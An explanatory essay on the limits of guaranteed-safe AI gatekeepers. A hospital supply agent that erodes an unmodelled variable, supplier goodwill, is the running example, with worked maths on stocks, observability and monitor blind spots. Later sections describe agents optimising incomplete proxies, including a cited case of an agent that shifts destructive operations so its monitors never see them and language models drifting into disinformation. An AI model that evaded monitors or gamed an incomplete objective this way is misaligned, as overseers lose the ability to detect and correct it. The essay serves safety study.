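# Variables a World Model Omits and the Effects That Accumulate in Them

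## What a verifier checks and what it leaves unchecked

A world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, which engineers use to predict what an action will do. Several proposals for safe AI would let a system act only after a separate program has proved, within the model, that the action keeps to agreed limits. Such a proof covers only what the model contains. A quantity the model omits can still change a little with every approved action. If it recovers slowly, these changes accumulate, even though each action was proved to keep to the limits, until something people care about breaks.

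*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common name and a definition. The group, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, objected that testers can find failures but cannot tell from a clean test how likely the next failure is. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The group wanted developers to supply a quantitative guarantee for AI systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants.

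### Three parts and a gate

A guaranteed safe system has three parts. Its world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. Its safety specification formally defines, in the model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. Its verifier checks whether, according to the model, the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof. If no proof can be found, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing resources grow.

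An advantage of this arrangement is that nobody needs to understand the AI that proposes the action. It can be an opaque neural network of any size, because the guarantee depends on the world model, the specification and the check. For the same reason, any fault in the world model carries over to the guarantee.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, called the resulting safeguard a "gatekeeper". In its main form, the gatekeeper is a workflow that ends before deployment. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, people review every change, another AI searches for a proof that the finished system is safe, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof. Dalrymple also described a version in which the verifier must certify, before each action, that a backup controller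 would very likely still be able to restore a safe state afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

Weaker gates, which offer no proof, already work on language-model agents. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers systems in which a fine-tuned language model simulates the outcome of each web action an agent proposes, and the agent takes the action only if the simulation predicts success. Two other verifiers in the survey, one for software patches and one for web actions, check only one step ahead.

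### One order, from proposal to approval

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its supplies. This is close to real plans. Dalrymple named supply chain and inventory management as a possible early use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme has since turned towards cybersecurity. Ammann wrote in the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", but still listed drug supply chains as a possible application.

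The hospital's world model tracks three variables: inventory, spending and delivery times. The specification requires that the chance of running out of any item stay very small and that spending stay within the budget.

One morning, surgical gloves are low after a busy weekend, and the agent proposes a rush order. The gatekeeper holds the order before it reaches the supplier. The verifier reads the number of gloves in stock, the money spent so far and the usual rush delivery time, and the model uses these to predict the inventory for each of the coming days. The predicted stock does not run out even with high demand, and the surcharge fits the budget. The verifier passes the order, and the gatekeeper releases it. The gloves arrive on time, and all three tracked variables match the model's predictions.

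To fill a rush order, a dispatcher at the supplier pulls a driver off another route and apologises to another customer. She does this willingly for a good client, but a little less willingly the next week. Each rush order uses up some of the supplier's goodwill towards the hospital, and the model has no variable for goodwill. The verifier treats the twentieth rush order exactly as it treated the first, because none of the variables it checks have changed. Eventually the supplier moves the hospital to the back of the queue, deliveries slow down, and the gloves run out. How long that takes depends on how much goodwill each order uses up and how quickly goodwill returns.

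Goodwill here is a state variable, a quantity whose present value helps determine what happens next. Two hospitals with the same stock, accounts and delivery record can expect different service tomorrow if one of them has used up its supplier's goodwill. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about models that an AI learns from data. Two histories can be interchangeable for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed to choose the safe action, so a model can be good enough for the task but not for safety. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that such models often leave out causal dependencies and operating assumptions altogether. An omitted variable is a state variable that affects outcomes people care about but is missing from the model.

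Goodwill is also a stock if it is measured by how much has been lost. A stock is a quantity that actions add to and that drains at some rate, possibly zero. Each rush order adds to the loss, and quiet weeks drain it. The recovery rate is the share that drains in each time step. The threshold is the level at which harm begins or a tracked variable starts to behave differently. For the hospital, it is the point at which the supplier stops giving it priority and delivery times jump. The lost goodwill is also a side effect, which is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task.

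Many other effects can build up while each action passes its check. An agent that handles complaints can close every ticket on time while its curt replies damage the company's reputation. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with agents that check a stored memory before relying on it, leaves reputational damage and delayed effects out of its scoring, so its harm rates include only harm "on the modelled consequences". On a server, each job may finish on schedule but fail to release a little memory, until the machine has none free. A coding agent may fix each fault by adding another outside library; the tests pass, but the program comes to depend on dozens of projects that strangers maintain. A farm scheduler may keep every field within its fertiliser limit while phosphorus builds up in the lake downstream.

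### The condition behind the approval

Dalrymple and colleagues foresaw that a model could omit relevant effects, and their definition includes a condition against it. They ask for a specification that encodes society's risk criteria and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee relative to the model. They also ask that the model cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification" and, where feasible, conservatively overapproximate them. A sound overapproximation allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more.

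The hospital's model fails the coverage condition. Its specification guards against running out of gloves. Rush orders use up goodwill, and the loss of goodwill slows deliveries, which empties the shelves. The effect on goodwill is therefore relevant to the specification, but the model omits it. Under the definition, the hospital never had a guaranteed safe system, although it had a sound verifier and a certificate for every order. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that run computer networks, says its own gates have the same limit. A change that passes a sound gate satisfies the modelled policies but is not guaranteed to be correct under "unmodelled state".

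The breach is easy to see afterwards, but the verifier cannot help anyone foresee it because it works inside the model. The formal definition in the paper's appendix shows this limit. It requires a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier whose result falls in a permissible range, but it does not specify what the model must contain.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. A model for ordering gloves can ignore the colour of the supplier's vans. It should not ignore the supplier's goodwill, because losing it can slow deliveries, but this is hard to recognise before deliveries slow down.

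The condition also covers only what the specification covers. Suppose the overworked supplier kept serving the hospital on time but let down a small clinic. People would care about that, but a specification about the hospital's shelves does not cover the clinic, so the model could still fully meet the condition.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that modellers could always list the variables that matter. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they wrote, it may be impossible "even to precisely define all the variables" that need modelling. An overapproximate model that lets delivery times take any value needs no variable for goodwill, but a verifier using it would approve hardly any plan. Seshia and colleagues expected overapproximating traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.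 Researchers still dispute whether anyone can meet the condition in an open environment.

Another response is to admit doubt about which model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single model with a set of theories and weight each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. If one theory in the set is correct, and even the theory that predicts the most harm puts the risk below the limit, then the true risk is below it too. A gatekeeper could compute a refined version of this bound for each proposed action and reject the action if the bound is too high. But the true theory must have some weight at the start. The method might well catch the problem if the set includes a theory with a hidden goodwill variable. Otherwise, even the theory that predicts the most harm omits goodwill, and in the simpler of the two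 settings they analyse, more data just concentrates belief on the available theories closest to the truth.

The check on the backup controller also omits the supplier's goodwill. A natural backup for the hospital is to stop all rush orders and buy through standard ones. Before each rush order, the model will certify that this backup would keep the shelves full, but that certification is based on the supplier's normal delivery times. Once the goodwill is gone, standard orders may arrive late too, because the backup depends on the same annoyed supplier as the main plan.

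### Wrong predictions and badly chosen limits

Two other failures can also leave a glove box empty on the ward, and the empty box looks the same whatever the cause. In the first, the model tracks the right variable but predicts it badly. For example, the hospital might have taken its delivery times from the supplier's brochure, when real deliveries take longer. That error is present from the first order, and anyone who compares predicted with actual arrivals can correct it.

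The model may also predict well while the specification sets the wrong limit. Suppose the specification lets inventory fall to one box of gloves per ward. The model correctly predicts that each ward will keep its box, so the verifier passes the plan, and the nurses start rationing gloves. Somebody has to raise the minimum, because better data would not help when the prediction is already correct.

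When the world model omits goodwill, its predictions still come true for each order, and the limits are sensible. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, which a runtime monitor does by checking observations against the model's predictions. The monitor would find no mismatch as long as the lost goodwill stayed below the threshold. It would then detect the slow deliveries, but they would look like an ordinary error in the model's delivery times. Simply entering the new, longer times could make things worse, because an agent that expects slow standard deliveries has more reason to place rush orders.

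A high accuracy score is weak evidence that a world model will work well in use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game models that language models wrote as code. One scored perfectly on its accuracy check and was at least 98% accurate on the positions its own search visited, but it still lost systematically because the small part it got wrong was the pivotal tactic. A check based on random play-throughs can easily miss a rule that rarely applies. Similarly, a model tested on a year of occasional rush orders would look excellent, because those orders would never bring the hospital near the threshold.

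Past records can be uninformative in a stricter sense. *agent-risk* (2026), on assessing changes to AI agents, describes a simplified case in which operators replace a gate that blocks every proposal with one that executes every proposal. Damage then depends on whether the system's state is stale, which the logs don't record. The old logs look the same whether the probability of a stale state is 0.1 or 0.9, but after the change, the probability of damage equals that probability. Operators could have told the two cases apart if they had logged whether the state was stale. A hospital that placed no rush orders before it bought the agent is in much the same position.

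Dalrymple and colleagues allow for error in the model. In their simplest example, the model has at most a small probability of being wrong at each step, so confidence in the proof falls gradually as the number of steps grows. The hospital's model, which omits goodwill, is instead right about the early deliveries and wrong about nearly all of them past the threshold. An engineer who measured its error rate in the first months would estimate it at close to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again, which makes each proof easier. Each new check starts from the current inventory, spending and delivery times but leaves out the goodwill already lost, which carries over from one period to the next.

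## How effects build up in a variable the model omits

One equation is enough to work out whether, and when, the hospital's rush orders will empty its shelves. Let z(t) be the goodwill lost by the end of day t, on a scale where each rush order costs half a unit. Let δ be what one day's orders add to the loss, and let ρ be the recovery rate. Then

z(t+1) = (1−ρ)z(t) + δ

Each day, a share ρ of the existing loss disappears and a new loss δ is added. Unreleased memory on a server or phosphorus in a lake can follow the same equation, with different values of δ and ρ.

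### From daily additions to a final level

Start with a supplier who has no grievance, so that z(0) = 0. After one day the loss is δ. After two days it is δ + (1−ρ)δ, because the first day's addition has shrunk by the factor 1−ρ and the second day has added a fresh δ. After t days it is

z(t) = δ[1 + (1−ρ) + (1−ρ)² + … + (1−ρ)^(t−1)]

The bracket holds a geometric series. If ρ is above zero, its sum gives

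z(t) = (δ/ρ)(1 − (1−ρ)^t)

As t grows, (1−ρ)^t shrinks towards zero, so the stock rises towards δ/ρ. At that level, the amount drained each day would equal the amount added, so the stock would stop growing.

Suppose that 2% of the lost goodwill returns each day, so ρ = 0.02, and that the supplier moves the hospital to the back of the queue once the loss reaches 60. An agent that places two rush orders a day adds δ = 1, and the loss levels off at 50, so deliveries never slow down. If the agent places three a day, δ = 1.5 and the loss rises toward 75. After t days it is 75(1 − 0.98^t), which is 59.8 on day 79 and 60.1 on day 80, when deliveries slow down. By then the verifier has passed 240 rush orders, each of which added less than 1% of the loss needed to cause the delay.

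The stock crosses the threshold only if δ is greater than ρ × threshold, which is 1.2 units a day here. Above that rate it always crosses eventually, though it can take a long time.

| Added per day (δ) | Recovery rate (ρ) | Level the stock approaches | First day at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 | never |
| 1.25 | 0.02 | 62.5 | 160 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 75 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 150 | 26 |
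| 1 | 0.015 | 66.7 | 153 |
| 1.5 | 0 | no limit | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | no limit | 600 |

Near the line, a small error in the recovery rate can change whether deliveries ever slow. Two rush orders a day never slow deliveries if 2% of the accumulated loss recovers each day, but if only 1.5% recovers, deliveries slow on day 153. When ρ = 0, nothing recovers, so the stock after t days is δt and eventually crosses the threshold for any positive δ. Even one rush order every five days would then slow deliveries after 600 days.

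The loss still accumulates if the certificates are shorter. If the hospital verifies its agent for 30 days at a time, with three rush orders a day, the first certificate starts from a loss of 0, the second from 34.1 and the third from 52.7. Deliveries slow on the twentieth day of the third certificate.

Looking further ahead does not help either. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe a car that merges a little assertively and hits nothing, but can set off a wave of braking in the traffic behind. They argue that locally acceptable decisions can add up to an unsafe outcome, and that a longer prediction horizon does not by itself solve the problem. It does not help the hospital because a model without goodwill predicts punctual deliveries for day 80 just as it does for day 1.

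### The value of 79 correct predictions

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a gradual loss of confidence, which follows a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of the first n steps, a policy proved to meet the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n. This is because the guarantee holds if the model is right at all n steps, and it is right at each step with probability at least 1−ε.

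With ε = 0.001 and n = 80, the formula gives about 92%. But at the hospital whose agent places three rush orders a day, failure on day 80 is certain.

The formula is valid if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance at each step, adding up the chances of error shows that the chance of no errors is at least 1−nε, which is 92.0% instead of 92.3%. But the formula also requires the chance of error to be small at every step, and a single day is enough to violate that. Leaving other causes of error aside, the model's chance of being wrong is zero on each of the first 79 days and one on day 80, and its record over those 79 days gives no sign of the coming error.

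A hospital could have what looks like solid evidence for ε = 0.001. If every day were an independent trial with the same chance of error, about 3,000 correct predictions in a row would support that bound with 95% confidence. With an agent that places two rush orders a day, the hospital would collect that many in a little over eight years, and the stock would never rise above 50. If the hospital then switches to an agent that places three a day, the loss starts close to 50 instead of zero and crosses 60 on the twenty-sixth day. The inference fails because the days were not independent trials. Each day's delivery depended on a stock that had built up over earlier days, and all the evidence came from a lower rate of ordering.

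The hospital also cannot fix the estimate by calibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent as a possibility.

Besides a low error rate, Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent the conditions under which it applies. A note that the hospital's model holds for at most two rush orders a day would have prevented the third. But to write that note, someone would first have to realise that the number of rush orders matters. If nobody does, the hospital has to rely on its monitor.

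### Two suppliers with the same record

This example compares two hypothetical suppliers. The strict one moves the hospital to the back of the queue once the lost goodwill reaches 60. The patient one complains just as much but never changes its service. We assume that lost goodwill below 60 has no effect on the three variables the hospital tracks: inventory, spending and delivery times.

If traffic and demand are the same in both cases, the hospital's records will then be the same with either supplier through day 79. Both records start from the same values. Suppose they agree up to some day and the loss is still below 60. The agent and the verifier both work from the record, so the agent proposes the same orders in both cases and the verifier approves the same ones. Both suppliers fill those orders in the same way while the loss is below 60, so the records also agree the next day. This continues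 until day 80, when the strict supplier's deliveries slow down.

A runtime monitor computes its verdict from the record, which through day 79 does not distinguish the strict supplier's customer from the patient supplier's. If the monitor warns the first customer by then, it also warns the second, who is in no danger. When luck varies, the probability of an alarm by day 79 is the same in both cases. A monitor tuned to raise a false alarm in at most 1% of harmless cases can therefore give early warning in at most 1% of harmful ones over the same period, however sophisticated its algorithm.

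The same goes for learning from experience. A manager who thought on day 1 that there was a 10% chance of having the strict supplier should still think so on day 79, because each day's record was equally likely with either supplier. This limits the Bayesian scheme of Bengio and colleagues. Even if its set of theories includes one with the threshold, 79 good days will not raise that theory's weight relative to the same theory without the threshold.

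### The observability test

Control theory has a general test for hidden states like this one. A system is observable if people can work out its internal state from its outputs. *Reconstructing Quantum States and Expectations via Dynamical Tomography* (2025), which applies the test to physics, defines two starting states as indistinguishable if they produce the same output at every later time. For a linear system, let the matrix A carry the state from one day to the next, and let the matrix C pick out what people measure. Two starting states x₁ and x₂ are indistinguishable if CAᵗx₁ = CAᵗx₂ for every t.

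We can describe the state of the hospital below the threshold with two variables, the gap between planned and actual glove inventory and the lost goodwill. Suppose that each day the agent closes half of any gap and 98% of the lost goodwill remains. The daily addition δ is the same whatever the starting state, so we can leave it out of the test. The matrix A has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.98). The hospital measures only the gap, so C is the row (1, 0).

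For two variables, the observability matrix consists of C with CA underneath. Its rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The second column is all zeros, so the matrix has rank one, but the system is observable only if the rank is two. Watching the inventory for longer adds rows such as (0.25, 0) and (0.125, 0), whose goodwill entries are also zero. A supplier with no grievance and one with 59 units of it therefore look the same in the inventory data. The linear model stops being accurate at the threshold, but a useful warning would have to come before then.

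Engineers also use a weaker condition called detectability. *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks* (2026) defines a system as detectable if all its unobservable variables are stable. With ρ = 0.02, lost goodwill is stable in the strict sense, because it drains away once the orders stop. An engineer who knows the stock equation can calculate the loss from the order book without measuring it. If the first guess is 20 units out, the error shrinks to about 4 units after 80 days, whereas with ρ = 0 it would stay at 20. But the engineer must already know that the stock exists, and a stable stock can still do harm, since three rush orders a day push this one towards 75.

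Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, apply similar mathematics to the monitors that watch AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, an agent starts to push the system in a harmful direction. Monitors may detect the push immediately, from what the agent attempts, or only later, once it has affected a variable they measure. They may also never detect it, in which case adding monitors, checking more often and reducing noise do not help. In a simulated two-variable system, a push in the undetectable direction left the monitors' estimate of the chance of a violation at its starting value.

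Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations without recording their targets. The agent can keep the count steady while shifting those operations from a scratch copy of the code to the main one. Monitors would need to record the targets to detect this, just as the hospital needs a way to track goodwill. The comparison is imperfect because Nagaraj and Lee's agent changes its behaviour, while the hospital's agent does the same thing on day 80 as on day 1.

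Good performance is weak evidence that a model represents the whole state. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) use "state sufficiency" for the requirement that a model represent different states of the world differently. The hospital's model fails this requirement because it represents a contented supplier and an exasperated one identically. The researchers tested three types of learned world model on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart. Some models earned high rewards but predicted their own internal states badly only a few steps ahead, and those that learned from images often misjudged velocities. In a version trained on 30 tasks, reward and predictive consistency showed no significant correlation. The researchers could compare the models with the simulator's true state, but a hospital has no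 such reference for its supplier's mood.

### Early signs and direct measurement

The proof with the two suppliers assumed that lost goodwill does not affect the tracked variables until the threshold. If it affects one of them earlier, the hospital may get some warning from the strict supplier's record. In the linear version, if lost goodwill widens the inventory gap by a small coefficient k, the second row of the observability matrix becomes (0.5, k). The rank then rises to two for any nonzero k, so in theory even a very small effect is enough to reveal the loss.

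Random variation in delivery times makes the effect of lost goodwill harder to detect. Suppose each unit of lost goodwill delays the hospital's daily delivery by three minutes. With three rush orders a day, the delay averages about 2.4 hours over days 41 to 60. If delivery times also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 12 hours, the average of 20 deliveries has a standard error of about 2.7 hours, which is larger than the delay itself.

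The agent can also hide the effect. Nagaraj and Lee note that a controller that holds a variable near its target suppresses the signal that a monitor of that variable relies on. If the hospital's agent responds to late deliveries by ordering sooner, the glove inventory will stay at its planned level. If it responds with more rush orders, it will also use up goodwill faster. A monitor should therefore track delivery times as well as inventory.

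Climate scientists have looked for early signs of this sort for years, usually critical slowing down. As a system nears some kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements vary more and each one resembles the last more closely. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) presents a method that relies on growing variance. In the sample runs it plots from several simulated systems, the warning came before the tipping point. The method requires either a measure of how far the underlying pressure on the system had risen at each measurement or an assumption that it rose in even steps.

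Whether people see a tipping point coming can depend on which variable they watch. According to *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (2024), a measurement that does not depend on some of the state variables may show no slowing beforehand. Researchers have called tipping points that arrive without warning "silent catastrophes". Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, gives an example from the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In several models, the strength of the circulation, which is the obvious thing to measure, shows no early warning before the collapse.

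A poorly chosen measurement can also make a tipping point seem further away than it is. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses one such case, in which an observer measures a mixture of two variables and mistakes it for the only one of them that is approaching a tipping point. If this critical variable contributes 1 unit of variance and the other contributes 10, the critical variable's contribution can double while the total rises only from 11 to 12.

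Another difficulty is that when conditions change quickly, the slowing may become detectable only long after the point of no return, as Lohmann shows.

The hospital's stock of lost goodwill would not show critical slowing down, because in the stock equation an extra unit fades by 2% a day whether the total is 10 or 59. A statistician with a perfect daily record of the stock would find no sign of the threshold by looking only for slower recovery, and would learn far more from the total.

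The hospital can measure that level. For example, a buyer might phone the dispatcher once a month and ask how the supplier is taking the rush orders. The answers would show that something is running out, but not whether the supplier is strict or patient, since both kinds would have lost the same goodwill. The hospital could then add goodwill to its model and ask what happens when the supplier loses patience.

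The hospital can also disturb the stock on purpose. On day 60 the loss is 52.7. Twenty extra rush orders that day would raise it to 62.7, and the strict supplier's deliveries would slow. If all rush orders then stopped, the loss would drop back below 60 after three days. The hospital would have learned about the threshold at a time it chose, while its shelves were full. A smaller burst that kept the loss below 60 would leave the tracked record unchanged, so the hospital would learn nothing from it. The test is also dangerous when ρ = 0, because the stock would never drain and the slow deliveries would be permanent. Finally, someone has to suspect that rush orders matter before the hospital would try the test.

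### Verifiers with a limited view

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) proves a related limit for AI systems that modify themselves. It treats the AI as a program and sets a safety condition for its behaviour on every possible input. The verifier has a restricted observational vocabulary, which here means that it inspects the program's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs. If the AI modifies itself so that its behaviour changes from safe to unsafe on just one input outside that set, everything the verifier inspects stays the same, and so does its verdict.

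This closely resembles the argument about the suppliers, in which two systems agree on everything that anyone checks but differ on something that matters. The preprint's argument is more general. A verifier that finishes its work can inspect only finitely many inputs, but the programs accept infinitely many, so every such verifier has a blind spot, even if the inspected set changes or grows at each stage. For any verifier that approves a program whenever all the behaviour it inspects is correct, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of self-modifications in which the verifier approves every version, although every version violates the safety condition. The only remedy is to inspect more, which shrinks the blind spot but doesn't remove it. In the hospital example, tracking goodwill would deal with goodwill but not with the next variable that nobody had thought of.

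The result does not transfer directly to the hospital. In the preprint, the AI changes while the safety condition stays fixed, but the hospital's agent need not change at all. The proof also doesn't involve accumulation, since one modification is enough to cause the violation, and that modification is deliberately placed outside what the verifier observes. The proof also relies heavily on an infinite supply of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can, in principle, check any single finite system exhaustively, though this may be impractical. A model of glove orders could easily be small enough to check in full, and the check would still miss goodwill if the model left it out.

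### How common such stocks are

None of these proofs shows how often the problem arises. Gumbau Mezquita calls it an empirical question whether any particular deployed system ever falls into the gap. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameter values illustrative and say calibration against real data is the central open problem.

The stock equation also doesn't show how often harm occurs with real suppliers, only that it requires δ to exceed ρ × threshold. If 10% of the lost goodwill returned each day instead of 2%, three rush orders a day would never push the loss above 15, and the agent would have to place more than twelve a day to cause trouble. The equation also assumes that additions are steady and that the stock drains in proportion to its size, whereas a real dispatcher might forget ten small favours within a week and resent one large one for years. Finding out how many real stocks drain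 slowly enough to matter requires measuring them.

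## When optimisation pushes costs into omitted variables

So far, the hospital's agent has used up goodwill by accident. Its job requires rush orders, and it would place just as many if they didn't improve its score. Now suppose the hospital scores the agent on the total cost of supplies, including storage. Keeping a spare crate of gloves costs $30 a month. Doing without it means one extra rush order a month, at a surcharge of $20. Replacing a crate with a rush order therefore improves the agent's score by $10 a month. The verifier still approves, and the score doesn't account for goodwill, so the agent keeps using goodwill up as long as doing so saves money.

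The loss follows the same stock equation in both cases, but the effect of greater capability differs. An agent that forecasts demand better needs fewer emergency orders and so does less accidental damage, while an agent that is better at cutting costs increases the loss by finding more crates to replace.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses harm that comes from competence. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, outcome-based objective brings about a catastrophe, meaning a result worse than an agent that knew nothing would produce. Preventing this through the objective alone would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe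 and still produces something useful. In one example, a coding agent for a power grid would struggle to get a single change accepted if it proposed changes at random. These conditions don't cover effects that accumulate by accident. Placing three rush orders a day is simple behaviour, but with the strict supplier it slows deliveries on day 80.

### A shared limit on everything people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a short proof of how an optimiser uses up whatever its objective leaves out. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. People's true utility U depends on all L attributes, but the agent's objective, called the proxy, includes only J of them, where J is less than L. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, links the attributes. C rises with each attribute, so once the limit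 is reached, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The agent changes the world gradually and pushes the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows.

If this process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there (Theorem 1). If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a mentioned attribute. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, so the process could not have settled in the old one.

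Reaching the minimum may do little harm. For example, the hospital can tolerate an annoyed supplier who can do no worse than answer the phone rudely. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, an agent can optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this result.

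A case with two attributes shows why the set must be bounded. Suppose utility and resource use both equal the sum of the two attributes. The agent can then raise one attribute to a million and lower the other to minus a million, and people are no worse off. To rule this out, trades have to become worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used to raise it. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

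### A content feed that passes its best point

Their worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four must add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Community well-being, in particular, is extremely hard to measure.

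Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below 0, and the agent raises the first two equally while cutting the last two equally.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trades raise utility. Because the constraint uses squares, cutting diversity slightly from 7 frees enough of the resource to raise revenue a lot from 1. Once all four attributes reach 5, further trades lower utility but still raise the proxy, so a manager who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Over the last 0.14-point rise in the proxy, utility falls by 1.86 points.

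The loss in this example is limited, because utility never falls below 14.1. It would still be limited if the attributes could go negative. The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it. The example therefore illustrates Theorem 1, and the way optimisation can overshoot, better than it illustrates the unlimited loss in Theorem 2.

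### Incomplete contracts and uneven incentives

Economists first encountered this problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people usually can't write one. They fail to think of some circumstances, leave out others because drafting is expensive, and omit terms that no court could verify. Designers of AI objectives leave gaps for much the same reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each a reward.

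People often cope with gaps in an objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that was not there during training. A human mover would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her good name. Law and custom in effect add a term to her contract. Similarly, an experienced hospital buyer knows without being told that suppliers get tired of doing favours. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the objective.

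Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. In one example, a building contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care, which she can't. For a fixed wage, he willingly does a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his attention into speed. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply similar reasoning to employees who look after an asset that nobody can value properly, such as customers' goodwill, and conclude that the employer should weaken the incentives for short-term output. For the hospital, that would mean rewarding the agent less for cutting costs, or not at all.

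The agent in Theorem 1 gives no weight to what the proxy leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead assumes an agent that partly shares its designer's aims and partly follows the evaluation. The paper proves that this agent still puts too little effort into the dimensions of quality that nobody evaluates, though it need not abandon them. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only the first. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to its designer's aims then splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50.

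Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators fall behind as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools interact. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 1,090. A team that writes one check per tool would cover at most 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9% with 100. These percentages count every dimension equally, though many of the unchecked ones may hardly matter.

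All these results depend on the measured and unmeasured goods competing. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with the economic ones and points out that tasks can also be complements, where effort on one makes the other easier. A hospital agent might save money by planning fewer, larger orders, and because the dispatcher would also prefer these, optimising for cost would build up goodwill.

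Both patterns appear in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The training data came from the audience's reactions, and nothing in the training scored honesty. They then used another model to look for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation, which became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same method, Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the audience liked its posts more. Competition between what a score measures and what it omits was common in these tasks, but a designer can't use the theory to predict whether it will occur in a particular task.

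### The agent behind the gatekeeper

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern a system that maximises a score, whereas a gatekeeper only filters proposals. If the agent making those proposals acts at random, the theorems do not apply, and any harm builds up by accident.

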